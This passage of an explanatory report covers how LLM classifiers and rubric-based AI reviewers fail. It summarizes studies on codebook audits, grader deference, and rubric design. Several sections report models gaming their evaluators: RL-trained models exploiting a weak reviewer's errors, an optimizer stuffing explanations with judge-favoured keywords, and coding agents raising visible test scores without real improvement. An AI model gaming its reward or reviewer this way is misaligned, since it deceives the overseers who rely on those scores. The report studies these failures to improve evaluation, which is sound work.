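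Tai and Li applied the audit to two codebooks from political science, with Llama as the classifier. The first sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. They used 573 reports for diagnosis and 1,045 for the held-out test. The second sorts politicians' statements after European Union summits into credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and descriptive. They used 172 statements for diagnosis and 321 for the held-out test.

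In the Pakistan codebook, "other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404. Llama correctly labeled only 42% of the reports in that category and labeled another 30% as assassinations. The codebook mainly described "other" as whatever did not fit elsewhere, with few positive criteria for choosing it. The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but under a note below it, the label applied whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds". The researchers rewrote "other" to cover reports with too little information about the attacker and target, and events outside every other category. They then changed the note so that a body counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim.

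Llama also had a recall of only 46% on government attacks on civilians, but the researchers blamed the human labels and left the category's entry unchanged. Coders had classified some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts as attacks on civilians, and nearly identical reports as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li print six such reports, and Llama gave all six the same label.

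Two rules in the summit codebook contradicted each other. One treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the other allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Of the 70 statements Llama labeled as descriptive, 29 belonged in other categories. The revised rule makes a "must" or "should" statement descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

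These are the F1 scores on the held-out samples.

| Codebook | Category | Before | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.031 to +0.185 |
| Pakistan | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | −0.027 to +0.088 |
| Pakistan | Riot (not edited) | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.005 to +0.090 |
| Pakistan | Average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.734 | −0.011 to +0.017 |
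| EU summits | Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 | +0.017 to +0.115 |
| EU summits | Credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.000 to +0.079 |
| EU summits | Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 | 0.000 to +0.101 |
| EU summits | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 | −0.063 to +0.023 |
| EU summits | Average of all four | 0.651 | 0.679 | 0.000 to +0.060 |

The gains were modest and mostly where the researchers expected them. The average for Pakistan hardly moved, partly because other categories got slightly worse. For example, recall for attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%. A company that tracked only the average would have concluded that the revision had no effect.

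Tai and Li compared their results with those of Mistral-7B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained on existing labeled reports from the Pakistan dataset. On the diagnostic sample, Mistral had a higher average F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.787 against 0.753), but a lower F1 on "other" (0.232 against 0.569).

The summit codebook also shows how much a written definition can leave out. After several rounds of training and revision, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When independent coders later applied the published text, alpha was only about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some difficult cases in discussion without writing the answers down. Like the independent coders, an AI reviewer has only the written definitions.

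Tai and Li also checked whether Llama was relying on category names instead of definitions. They replaced each name with a neutral code, such as L001, and left the definitions unchanged. The F1 for "other" fell from 0.404 to 0.235, so the name had been helping. Scores for the summit categories changed little. They concluded that misleading names had not caused the errors they were investigating and kept the names.

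The F1 score for "riot" rose from 0.667 to 0.804 when the category's name was hidden. The word's ordinary meaning may have interfered with the codebook's definition, which includes clashes between groups, even non-political ones. A classifier and a reviewer that both rely on the ordinary meaning of a category's name can agree without either applying the definition.

A codebook revision that helps one model can hurt another. The Pakistan revisions also helped Gemma, but the summit revision did not produce the same gains on held-out data. Gemma had particular trouble with statements that credited both a politician's own government and the EU for the same outcome, so the researchers wrote a rule for those. The rule raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. When the classifier and reviewer are different models, a company should test a revised codebook on both.

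The audit takes fairly little work, since a person reads only a few documents for each problem. The diagnoses also held up in nearly all of 200 repeated draws with only 20 documents per category. But the audit depends on human labels. A higher F1 shows that the model reproduces those labels better, but the new definition could still be wrong. Tai and Li suggest a stronger test, in which independent people apply both versions of the definition.

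### The "previous dose" experiment

A classifier and a reviewer can also read the same word differently because they see it at different stages of the work. Ekekezie (2026) studied this with the word "previous" in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the record also lists "Previous Dose: 15mg". An AI assistant proposes raising the dose to 25 mg and is instructed to name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change, but a model that matches the words to the record will choose 15 mg.

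A grader then objects to the assistant's draft, and a third model decides whether the grader is right. Ekekezie wrote the drafts and objections in advance, with help from Claude models, and tested only the third model. Each example had three versions.

| Condition | Dose in the draft | The grader's objection | Is the grader right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 20 mg | The record lists 15 mg as the previous dose | No |
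| Incorrect draft, transparent | 15 mg | Reverting means returning to the dose before the proposed change | Yes |
| Incorrect draft, opaque | 15 mg | The dose is wrong, with no explanation of what reverting means | Yes |

Ekekezie tested six models at different levels of reasoning effort, which gave 21 configurations and 12,600 trials. The scores are balanced accuracy, so a model that always agreed with the grader would get 0.5.

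GPT-5.2 had the lowest score, 0.156, when it ran without reasoning, and reached 0.942 at its highest setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort, for about 5% of the cost per trial. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.000 at two settings, but it had helped write the test material, so its results may be inflated.

Models that made mistakes usually followed the field label. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted the grader's mistaken objection in all 200 trials with a correct draft, and rejected the grader's correct objection in 160 of 200 opaque trials. Both errors favor the number in the "previous" field, so deference to the grader alone cannot explain them.

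Ekekezie had another model classify the explanations for the wrong verdicts. When the draft was correct, 870 of 1,310 explanations never mentioned the right interpretation, and another 431 mentioned it but followed the label anyway. In a similar example about software versions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that returning to the current version was "logically the correct action", but agreed with the grader because the record did not label that version "previous". The reason a model gives may not be what caused its verdict.

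The main limitation is that all the trials come from ten artificial base examples, each repeated many times. All ten depended on the word "previous", and the right answer was always in the field labeled "current", so a model could have scored perfectly by always choosing that field. The opaque objections were also confusing in nine of the ten examples. They rejected 15 mg as the previous dose and then gave 15 mg as the previous dose, so some models may have been rejecting a bad argument. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

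A complaint pipeline could have the same problem. Suppose the codebook tells staff to restore "the previous category" when the safety team declines a case. If a complaint has moved from "delivery" to "billing" and the classifier now proposes "safety incident", a reviewer checking the record may choose "delivery" instead of "billing". Ekekezie recommends spelling out what such words refer to at every stage. The codebook could replace the phrase with "the category the complaint had immediately before this change".

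### Some categories have no single correct reading

The word "previous" had one correct meaning in those examples, but some categories have several defensible ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible contains passages that might count, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the book is a borderline case.

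A term in a category definition can be ambiguous or vague. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Defining a term can remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but borderline cases may remain. If the company defines a safety incident as any complaint about dangerous heat, someone still has to decide how hot a charger must be to count as dangerous.

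When a model makes that decision, its own value judgment replaces the user's, but the result looks like an ordinary application of the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling". Adding a reviewer can make the problem worse. If both models classify a hot charger as a billing matter, their agreement makes the label look certain, even though nobody at the company has decided how much heat is acceptable.

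This changes how people running an audit should interpret agreement between models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study where several AI judges applied broad ethical rules and often disagreed. Its researchers treated the disagreement as a fault and tried to make the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that disagreement can reveal a real choice between reasonable positions, and that complete agreement might be more troubling because it would suggest that only one answer was possible. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes a similar point about hate speech labeling. AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can hide informative disagreement among people.

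However, a company cannot leave every complaint open to interpretation, because it has to send the charger somewhere and should treat customers with the same problem the same way. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks where a complete codebook gives each document one correct label, and accept that different projects need different definitions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. The two positions are compatible if the people responsible for a category choose its meaning openly and can change it later. Their choice makes some labels correct for the company's purposes without making every other definition wrong.

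### When to repair a definition and when to decide

When the codebook already has a rule for a case but words it unclearly, the wording can be fixed without changing policy. For example, the complaint codebook might define a safety incident as any report of burning, while a note below it mentions only injuries. The note can be corrected to match the definition. But if the codebook has no rule for whether a refund or a hazard takes priority when a complaint mentions both, the company should decide, not the classifier and reviewer, even though the choice may be easy.

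The line between the two is not always clear. Tai and Li treated their change to the assassination entry as a repair because the definition already required deliberate targeting. But the original note explicitly included bodies with bullet wounds, and the revision moved some of those cases to "other". They were choosing between two conflicting parts of the codebook. The human labels gave their choice some support, but someone who knew why the original team wrote the note might have chosen differently.

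Halterman and Keith suggest two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. It should address every feature that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working separately with only the text should agree almost perfectly. If they disagree at first but accept the same interpretation after discussion, the company can write it down. If they still disagree because they want the category to serve different purposes, better wording will not resolve their disagreement.

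Models can help find cases that the definitions don't clearly settle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The system will miss a case if every paraphrase leads the model to the same questionable reading, so people also need to review some of the cases where the verdicts agree.

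It may also have to accept that some past results cannot be scored. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the researchers found that their codebook had left a boundary undefined and that one annotator had consistently read it differently from the others. They added a rule for future use but reported the affected items as not measurable, instead of deciding afterwards who had been right. The complaints department could do the same with its complaints about hot chargers. Until someone sets a rule, neither "billing" nor "safety incident" counts as an error, and the reviewer should send these complaints to a person.

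## Is the fault in the criteria or in the reviewer that applies them?

When a wrong label passes an audit, either the reviewer misapplied a criterion or the criteria never required the right label. Two comparisons help separate these causes. In the first, a stronger reviewer judges the same outputs against the same criteria. If it disagrees with the original reviewer, the original probably misapplied a criterion. In the second, strong reviewers judge the outputs again without the criteria. If they reject an output that they approved when using the criteria, the criteria probably omit something important or give it too little weight.

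Under the original four complaint criteria, a stronger reviewer would return the same four findings about the charger, so the first comparison would show no difference. If the company hides the rubric and asks which category fits the complaint, a strong reviewer will probably answer "safety incident". Once the company adds the fifth criterion, which requires "safety incident" for any report of burning, a careless reviewer might still pass "billing", but a stronger one with the same five criteria should reject it.

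Suppose staff reread a sample of complaints and find 100 wrong labels that the review agent passed. A stronger reviewer with the same rubric rejects 20 of them. Without the rubric, it rejects 70 of the other 80. The company can then attribute about 20 of the errors to the agent misapplying the rubric and about 70 to the rubric's criteria. The last 10 need another explanation, such as evidence that neither reviewer saw.

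Vague wording makes it harder to tell whether the criteria or the reviewer is at fault. If a weak reviewer accepts "billing" as an "appropriate" label and a strong one rejects it, the weak reviewer seems to have misapplied the criterion, but the wording allows both readings. Criteria that depend on unwritten knowledge cause a similar problem. Dücker and colleagues sorted their 2,464 banking criteria by what a verifier has to do to check them. About 5% mainly required knowledge of accounting conventions, such as which figures should be negative, and the criteria often don't state these conventions. A strong model may already know the conventions, so switching to a strong model can hide the gap in the criteria.

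Comparing several reviewers on the same items can help expose faulty wording. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports five cases in which all five judges gave a text the top score for coherence, one level above the human label. The rubric described that score in absolute terms. When different models make the same mistake on the same phrase, the phrase may be the cause, but the study did not reword it to check.

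### Weak and strong reviewers with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons while training models by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that earn a high reward. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. All the weights were positive, so the reward was

reward = (total weight of the criteria marked as met) / (total weight of all criteria)

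The researchers ran the training four times, with a weak and a strong reviewer in each subject. A panel of three frontier models that played no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training began, the researchers compared each reviewer's findings with the panel's majority vote. The figures are shares of all the criteria judged.

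| Reviewer | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Credited a criterion the panel rejected | Rejected a criterion the panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

To see how training affected these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the reviewer credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

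exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

Counting only new credits separates what the model is currently learning from mistakes the reviewer was already making.

With the weak reviewer, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit went to answers that the panel thought did not deserve it. The reward from the weak reviewer rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's findings rose much less and then leveled off. With the strong reviewer, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

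Larger versions of Qwen, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points when trained on the medical questions with the weak reviewer. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the medical model trained with the weak reviewer improved from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong reviewer finished at 0.316.

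### Three kinds of application error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training reviewer credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They used language models to describe why each error happened and to sort the descriptions into three groups. The examples here come from the invented complaints department.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The explanation must quote both the refund request and the damage, but it quotes only the refund request |
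| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The explanation must give a reason for ruling out a hazard, and the reviewer infers one |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The explanation must mention burning, and the reviewer accepts "a faulty product" |

The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was marking a criterion as met when one of its required parts was missing. Reviewers made this error even though the grading instructions required them to return "true" only if every part was met. The weak reviewer made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better reviewer will therefore probably make fewer errors of the same types.

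The researchers also found a warning sign that does not need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. Seeing the rubric makes less difference as the model learns to write answers that satisfy it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked at about the same time. However, its standard is answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself is wrong.

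### Strong judges with and without the rubric

For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues paired the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong reviewer, using the same 500 prompts. The three panel members judged each pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

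The same judges gave both sets of verdicts, so one weak judge cannot explain the reversal. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
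| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell in all four training runs. Using the strong reviewer instead of the weak one cut the fall by more than half in both subjects but did not eliminate it.

The researchers then used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what they rewarded. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

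These presence criteria were often better than the ones in the complaint rubric. About half of the total weight belonged to criteria that required a specific claim, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, so an answer couldn't meet them with just any fact. But such criteria don't discourage false statements elsewhere in the answer, so a model can list many claims, get credit for the required ones and lose little for the rest.

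The researchers' counts of claims fit this account. When the model satisfied more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria satisfied (−0.01). The longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims.

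A classifier must choose one label, so it cannot hedge by adding "safety incident" to "billing", but it can still lengthen its explanation. If the rubric gives most of its weight to the explanation, a wrong label with a long justification can outscore a right label with a short one.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis with HealthBench's rubrics, in which presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the main analysis. On 33.0% of prompts, excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't, compared with 70.4% in the main analysis. A better balance of criteria may explain the difference, but the model had also not been trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

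### Limits of the evidence

The panel consists of models and may be wrong. In a separate test of agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training reviewer, scored about the same as the panel members, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. These figures support treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker reviewer, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-reviewer runs may have been correct.

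Requiring all three judges to agree makes the exploitation rate a more conservative estimate, but less so than if the judges erred independently. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so closely correlated that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

The judges in the second comparison also had some criteria. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Long lists with errors were the trained model's main weakness, so the experiment compared detailed rubrics with a general standard that favored short, accurate answers. A company that valued completeness more might not accept that standard. But the judges also found more factual errors in the trained model's answers, and few companies would consider that a matter of taste.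 No human experts compared the two sets of answers.

The explanation based on presence criteria rests on correlations. To test it directly, researchers would have to change the balance of the rubrics, retrain the model and see whether quality still fell. Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this, and they ran each configuration only once. Their second comparison is strong evidence that general quality fell despite high rubric scores, but weaker evidence about why.

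### When judging without criteria is unreliable

The second comparison also assumes that strong reviewers can recognize a right answer without help. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this more directly by removing parts of the grading instructions. Six model configurations graded answers to 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, and finally with neither. Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges.

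| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judges had the official answer. Without the official answer, they gave scores that were higher by 7.4% of full marks. They could still tell good answers from bad ones when they could solve the question themselves, as with a mathematics problem, but when they needed the official answer to check a response, the differences between their scores shrank to about a third of their former size.

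A new complaint has no official answer, but the charger case resembles the mathematics problem because most people can work out that burning is a hazard. Other labels depend on rules that only the company knows. The company might, for example, send all complaints about one supplier's chargers to a separate team. A strong reviewer without the rubric would reject these correct labels, and the company might wrongly conclude that its rubric was at fault. For such categories, a reviewer working without the audit criteria should still see the codebook.

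Lin's results also show that whether a stronger reviewer is worth paying for depends on what the rubric contains. With the full rubric, six configurations of more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones. Without the official answer, a judge's reasoning effort began to matter because the judge had to solve the question again to grade it. Lin had no human graders, and even the cheaper judges were recent, capable models, so the study does not show how a much weaker reviewer would do.

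### How accurately do strong reviewers apply criteria?

If strong reviewers still make many application errors, the first comparison will miss some of them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measures these errors with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labeled cases in which a model decides whether an output meets one criterion. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and records of coding agents' work, which average about 49,400. The scores are balanced accuracy, so a judge that guesses gets 50.

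| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models did about as well as the human annotators, but still had average error rates of 5.3% for research and 10.6% for coding. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong reviewer in the medical experiment, had more than twice the best model's error rate on coding records, so a reviewer that is strong enough for one audit may be too weak for another.

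RuVerBench measures how well models apply fairly good criteria, because the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous, impossible to verify or made up of several independent conditions. Models may do worse in real audits. Judges with similar scores also make different mistakes. On average, the three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. GPT-5.4 was strict in coding, where it tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, but more permissive about research reports. A company that uses only one strong model for the first comparison may mistake that model's tendencies for correct judgments.

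Human labels give a firmer reference than another model's judgments. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used human labels to check verifiers that decide whether an AI agent has completed a web task. They upgraded an existing verifier, WebVoyager, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and built a new one, the Universal Verifier, that also runs on GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier writes success criteria for each task before seeing what the agent did, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

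| Verifier | False accepts, first set | False rejects, first set | False accepts, second set | False rejects, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The stronger model greatly reduced false accepts but rejected more successful runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model. The first set, of 140 runs, supports this, but the developers had used that set while refining the design. On the second set, of 106 runs, changing WebVoyager's model raised Youden's J from 0.28 to 0.54, and the Universal Verifier reached only 0.61. By that measure, most of the improvement there came from the model.

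The developers attribute about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with human labels to better rubrics, although they call the evidence for this anecdotal. The redesign also changed which screenshots the verifier saw, so the final comparison cannot separate the effect of better rubrics from the effect of better screenshot selection.

### Stricter instructions change which errors a reviewer makes

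A company may prefer to give its existing reviewer more detailed instructions, since that is cheaper than replacing the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested both changes with 600 difficult questions and an AI-written answer to each. Ten models, which could see the verified answers, decided whether each AI-written answer was right. They did this with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort.

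On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time, and the prompt's level of detail hardly affected this. It did affect leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, it would wrongly accept about 17 answers and wrongly reject about 4. With the longest, it would wrongly accept about 11 and wrongly reject about 10.

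The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash erred almost entirely by accepting wrong answers, whatever its instructions, while on some of the harder items, three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct answers. Lower reasoning effort made no clear difference. The study counted a verdict as correct, without further checking, whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on it, so it could not detect errors that nearly all the judges shared.

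Strict instructions can also make a reviewer less accurate. On RuVerBench's coding records, a prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2. The order of the output can matter too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that judges accepted more criteria, including ones they should have rejected, when they gave the verdict before the critique rather than after it.

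### Structured review of code and proofs

Another option is to keep the reviewer's model and divide its work into stages. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a public number theory competition. Participants submitted written proofs, and most also sent supporting code. The organizers' pipeline first runs the code and records what happens. One AI agent then summarizes the proof and lists its problems, another does the same for the code, and a third looks for conflicts between the two summaries. Finally, a grader marks the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

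Three models graded 137 submissions with and without the pipeline, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human experts.

| | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline | Proofs, without pipeline | Proofs, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the expert | 54.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Called correct when the expert disagreed (share of all verdicts) | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 4.9% |

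The pipeline clearly improved the grading of code, though from a low base. A grader that called every piece of code "partial" would also have agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time. For proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter. They accepted fewer flawed proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%.

The results may differ because the pipeline gave the graders new facts about the code, such as whether a program ran and whether a formal proof contained an unproved step. For the written proofs, it offered mainly another reading by the same model. Sorani and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so this is a guess. The human verdicts also have weaknesses, since only one expert graded each part of a submission, and the experts had read AI-written summaries before grading the proofs and most of the code.

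In the complaint audit, a comparable new fact would be a record of the customer's earlier reports or an inspection of the charger. If the company only asks the same reviewer to summarize the complaint before judging it, the reviewer may become stricter without becoming more accurate.

### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

| What the comparisons find | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
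| The current reviewer passes the label, but stronger ones reject it with the same rubric | Application error | Use a better reviewer, or give the current one simpler criteria and fewer at a time |
| Strong reviewers pass the label with the rubric and reject it without | Faulty criteria | Add the missing condition, or change how much it counts |
| Strong reviewers disagree with one another about the same criterion | Vague wording or an undefined category | Settle the meaning and write it down |
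| Strong reviewers pass the label both ways, but staff know it is wrong | Missing evidence, an unwritten rule or a shared error | Show the reviewers more, write down the rule, or send such cases to a person |

It makes sense to run the second comparison before paying for a stronger reviewer. If the criteria are faulty, that reviewer would still send the charger complaint to billing.

Adding criteria also doesn't help if the reviewer can't apply the existing ones, and it may do harm. On RuVerBench's coding records, every model tested lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when it had to check four or five criteria in one request. The effect was small for research reports, so the length of the material seems to matter. Taking a majority vote over several attempts by the same model helped somewhat, and most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

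Stricter instructions are reasonable when the reviewer is about as accurate as it needs to be but makes the wrong kind of error. For example, a complaints department might prefer a reviewer that wrongly rejects more classifications to one that misses a fire hazard.

After fixing the criteria or the reviewer, the company should repeat both comparisons, since one fault can hide another. A reviewer that marks almost every criterion as met will pass the charger complaint whether or not the new criterion about burning is well written. The company can see whether that criterion works only when a more careful reviewer applies it.

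## What changes when outputs are revised, selected or trained to pass the review?

In the complaint audit, the reviewer judged each label once. In many pipelines, the classifier revises what the reviewer rejected, the reviewer picks from several candidates, or developers train the classifier to earn approval. Each of these methods favors outputs that pass, including those the reviewer passes by mistake, so the same weakness does more damage than it would in a one-time audit.

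| Level of pressure | In the complaints department | Why the reviewer's mistakes count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | The reviewer judges each label once | Each mistake affects one item |
| Revision | The classifier reads the critique and resubmits | A correct rejection can turn into a false accept, but a false accept never comes back for a second look |
| Selection | The classifier writes ten answers and the reviewer picks the best | One overrated wrong answer among the ten is enough |
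| Training | Developers adjust the classifier to earn more passes | Whatever earned an undeserved pass becomes more common in later answers |

### Revision after feedback

The complaint audit passed 968 of 1,000 labels, 135 of them wrong, and rejected 32, 15 of them wrong. Suppose all 32 were rejected because their explanations lacked a quotation. The classifier adds quotations without changing the labels, and all 32 pass on resubmission. The company now has 1,000 approved labels, of which 150 are wrong, the same 15% error rate as without an audit. Correcting all 15 wrong labels among the 32 would have lowered the rate only to 13.5%, because the audit had already approved the other 135.

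Revision can still improve answers. Zhang and colleagues had a judge choose one to three improvements from a list of eight and write feedback. A second model then revised its answer once. The average score from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

Results are harder to interpret when the judge that gives the feedback also assigns the scores. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a model revised patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. The judge's overall score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the model saw the judge's feedback, compared with 6.33 when it revised without seeing it. The extra 0.38 could reflect better patents or a better fit to the judge, and the paper warns against assuming that professionals would see the same improvement. The judge rated the quality of the figures 2.61 points higher on average than patent attorneys did. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking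 in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested for this problem directly by having human annotators score essays by the same criteria as the model that gave the feedback. A significant gap between the two sets of scores counted as gaming.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviews contracts and compliance documents. A program repeatedly rewrote the classifier's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The LLM judge compared the classifier's explanations with human ones and gave higher scores to those containing certain keywords. The program's rewritten instructions therefore made the classifier start every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the classifier became no more precise at finding defects. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each result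 comes from one run, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

The same system lets the program revise a rejected change up to three times, with access to the grader's objections. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may just be better tailored to the grader. The system's checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. The grader had approved six of these before tests showed that they made the classifier worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

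Scores on automated tests can also rise without real improvement. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had AI agents try to improve code over many rounds. In 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the agents raised the score they could see without improving performance on the real task.

### Redrawing until an answer passes

The classifier could instead discard a rejected answer and start again. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exactly what this achieves. Let s be the share of drafts that pass, which is ea + (1−e)(1−r) in the notation of the complaint audit. If the classifier makes up to N independent attempts and the first one to pass stands, then

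P(approved and correct) = [(1−e)(1−r) / s] × [1 − (1−s)^N]

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, so more items end up with an approved label. The first factor is the share of passing drafts that are correct, and it does not depend on N. For the complaint audit it is 0.861, so 13.9% of approved labels are wrong whether the classifier gets one attempt or a hundred. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point by comparing proof checkers with ordinary software tests. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a program can keep trying until it succeeds, but ordinary tests sometimes accept wrong code, and extra attempts do not help to tell real successes from false ones.

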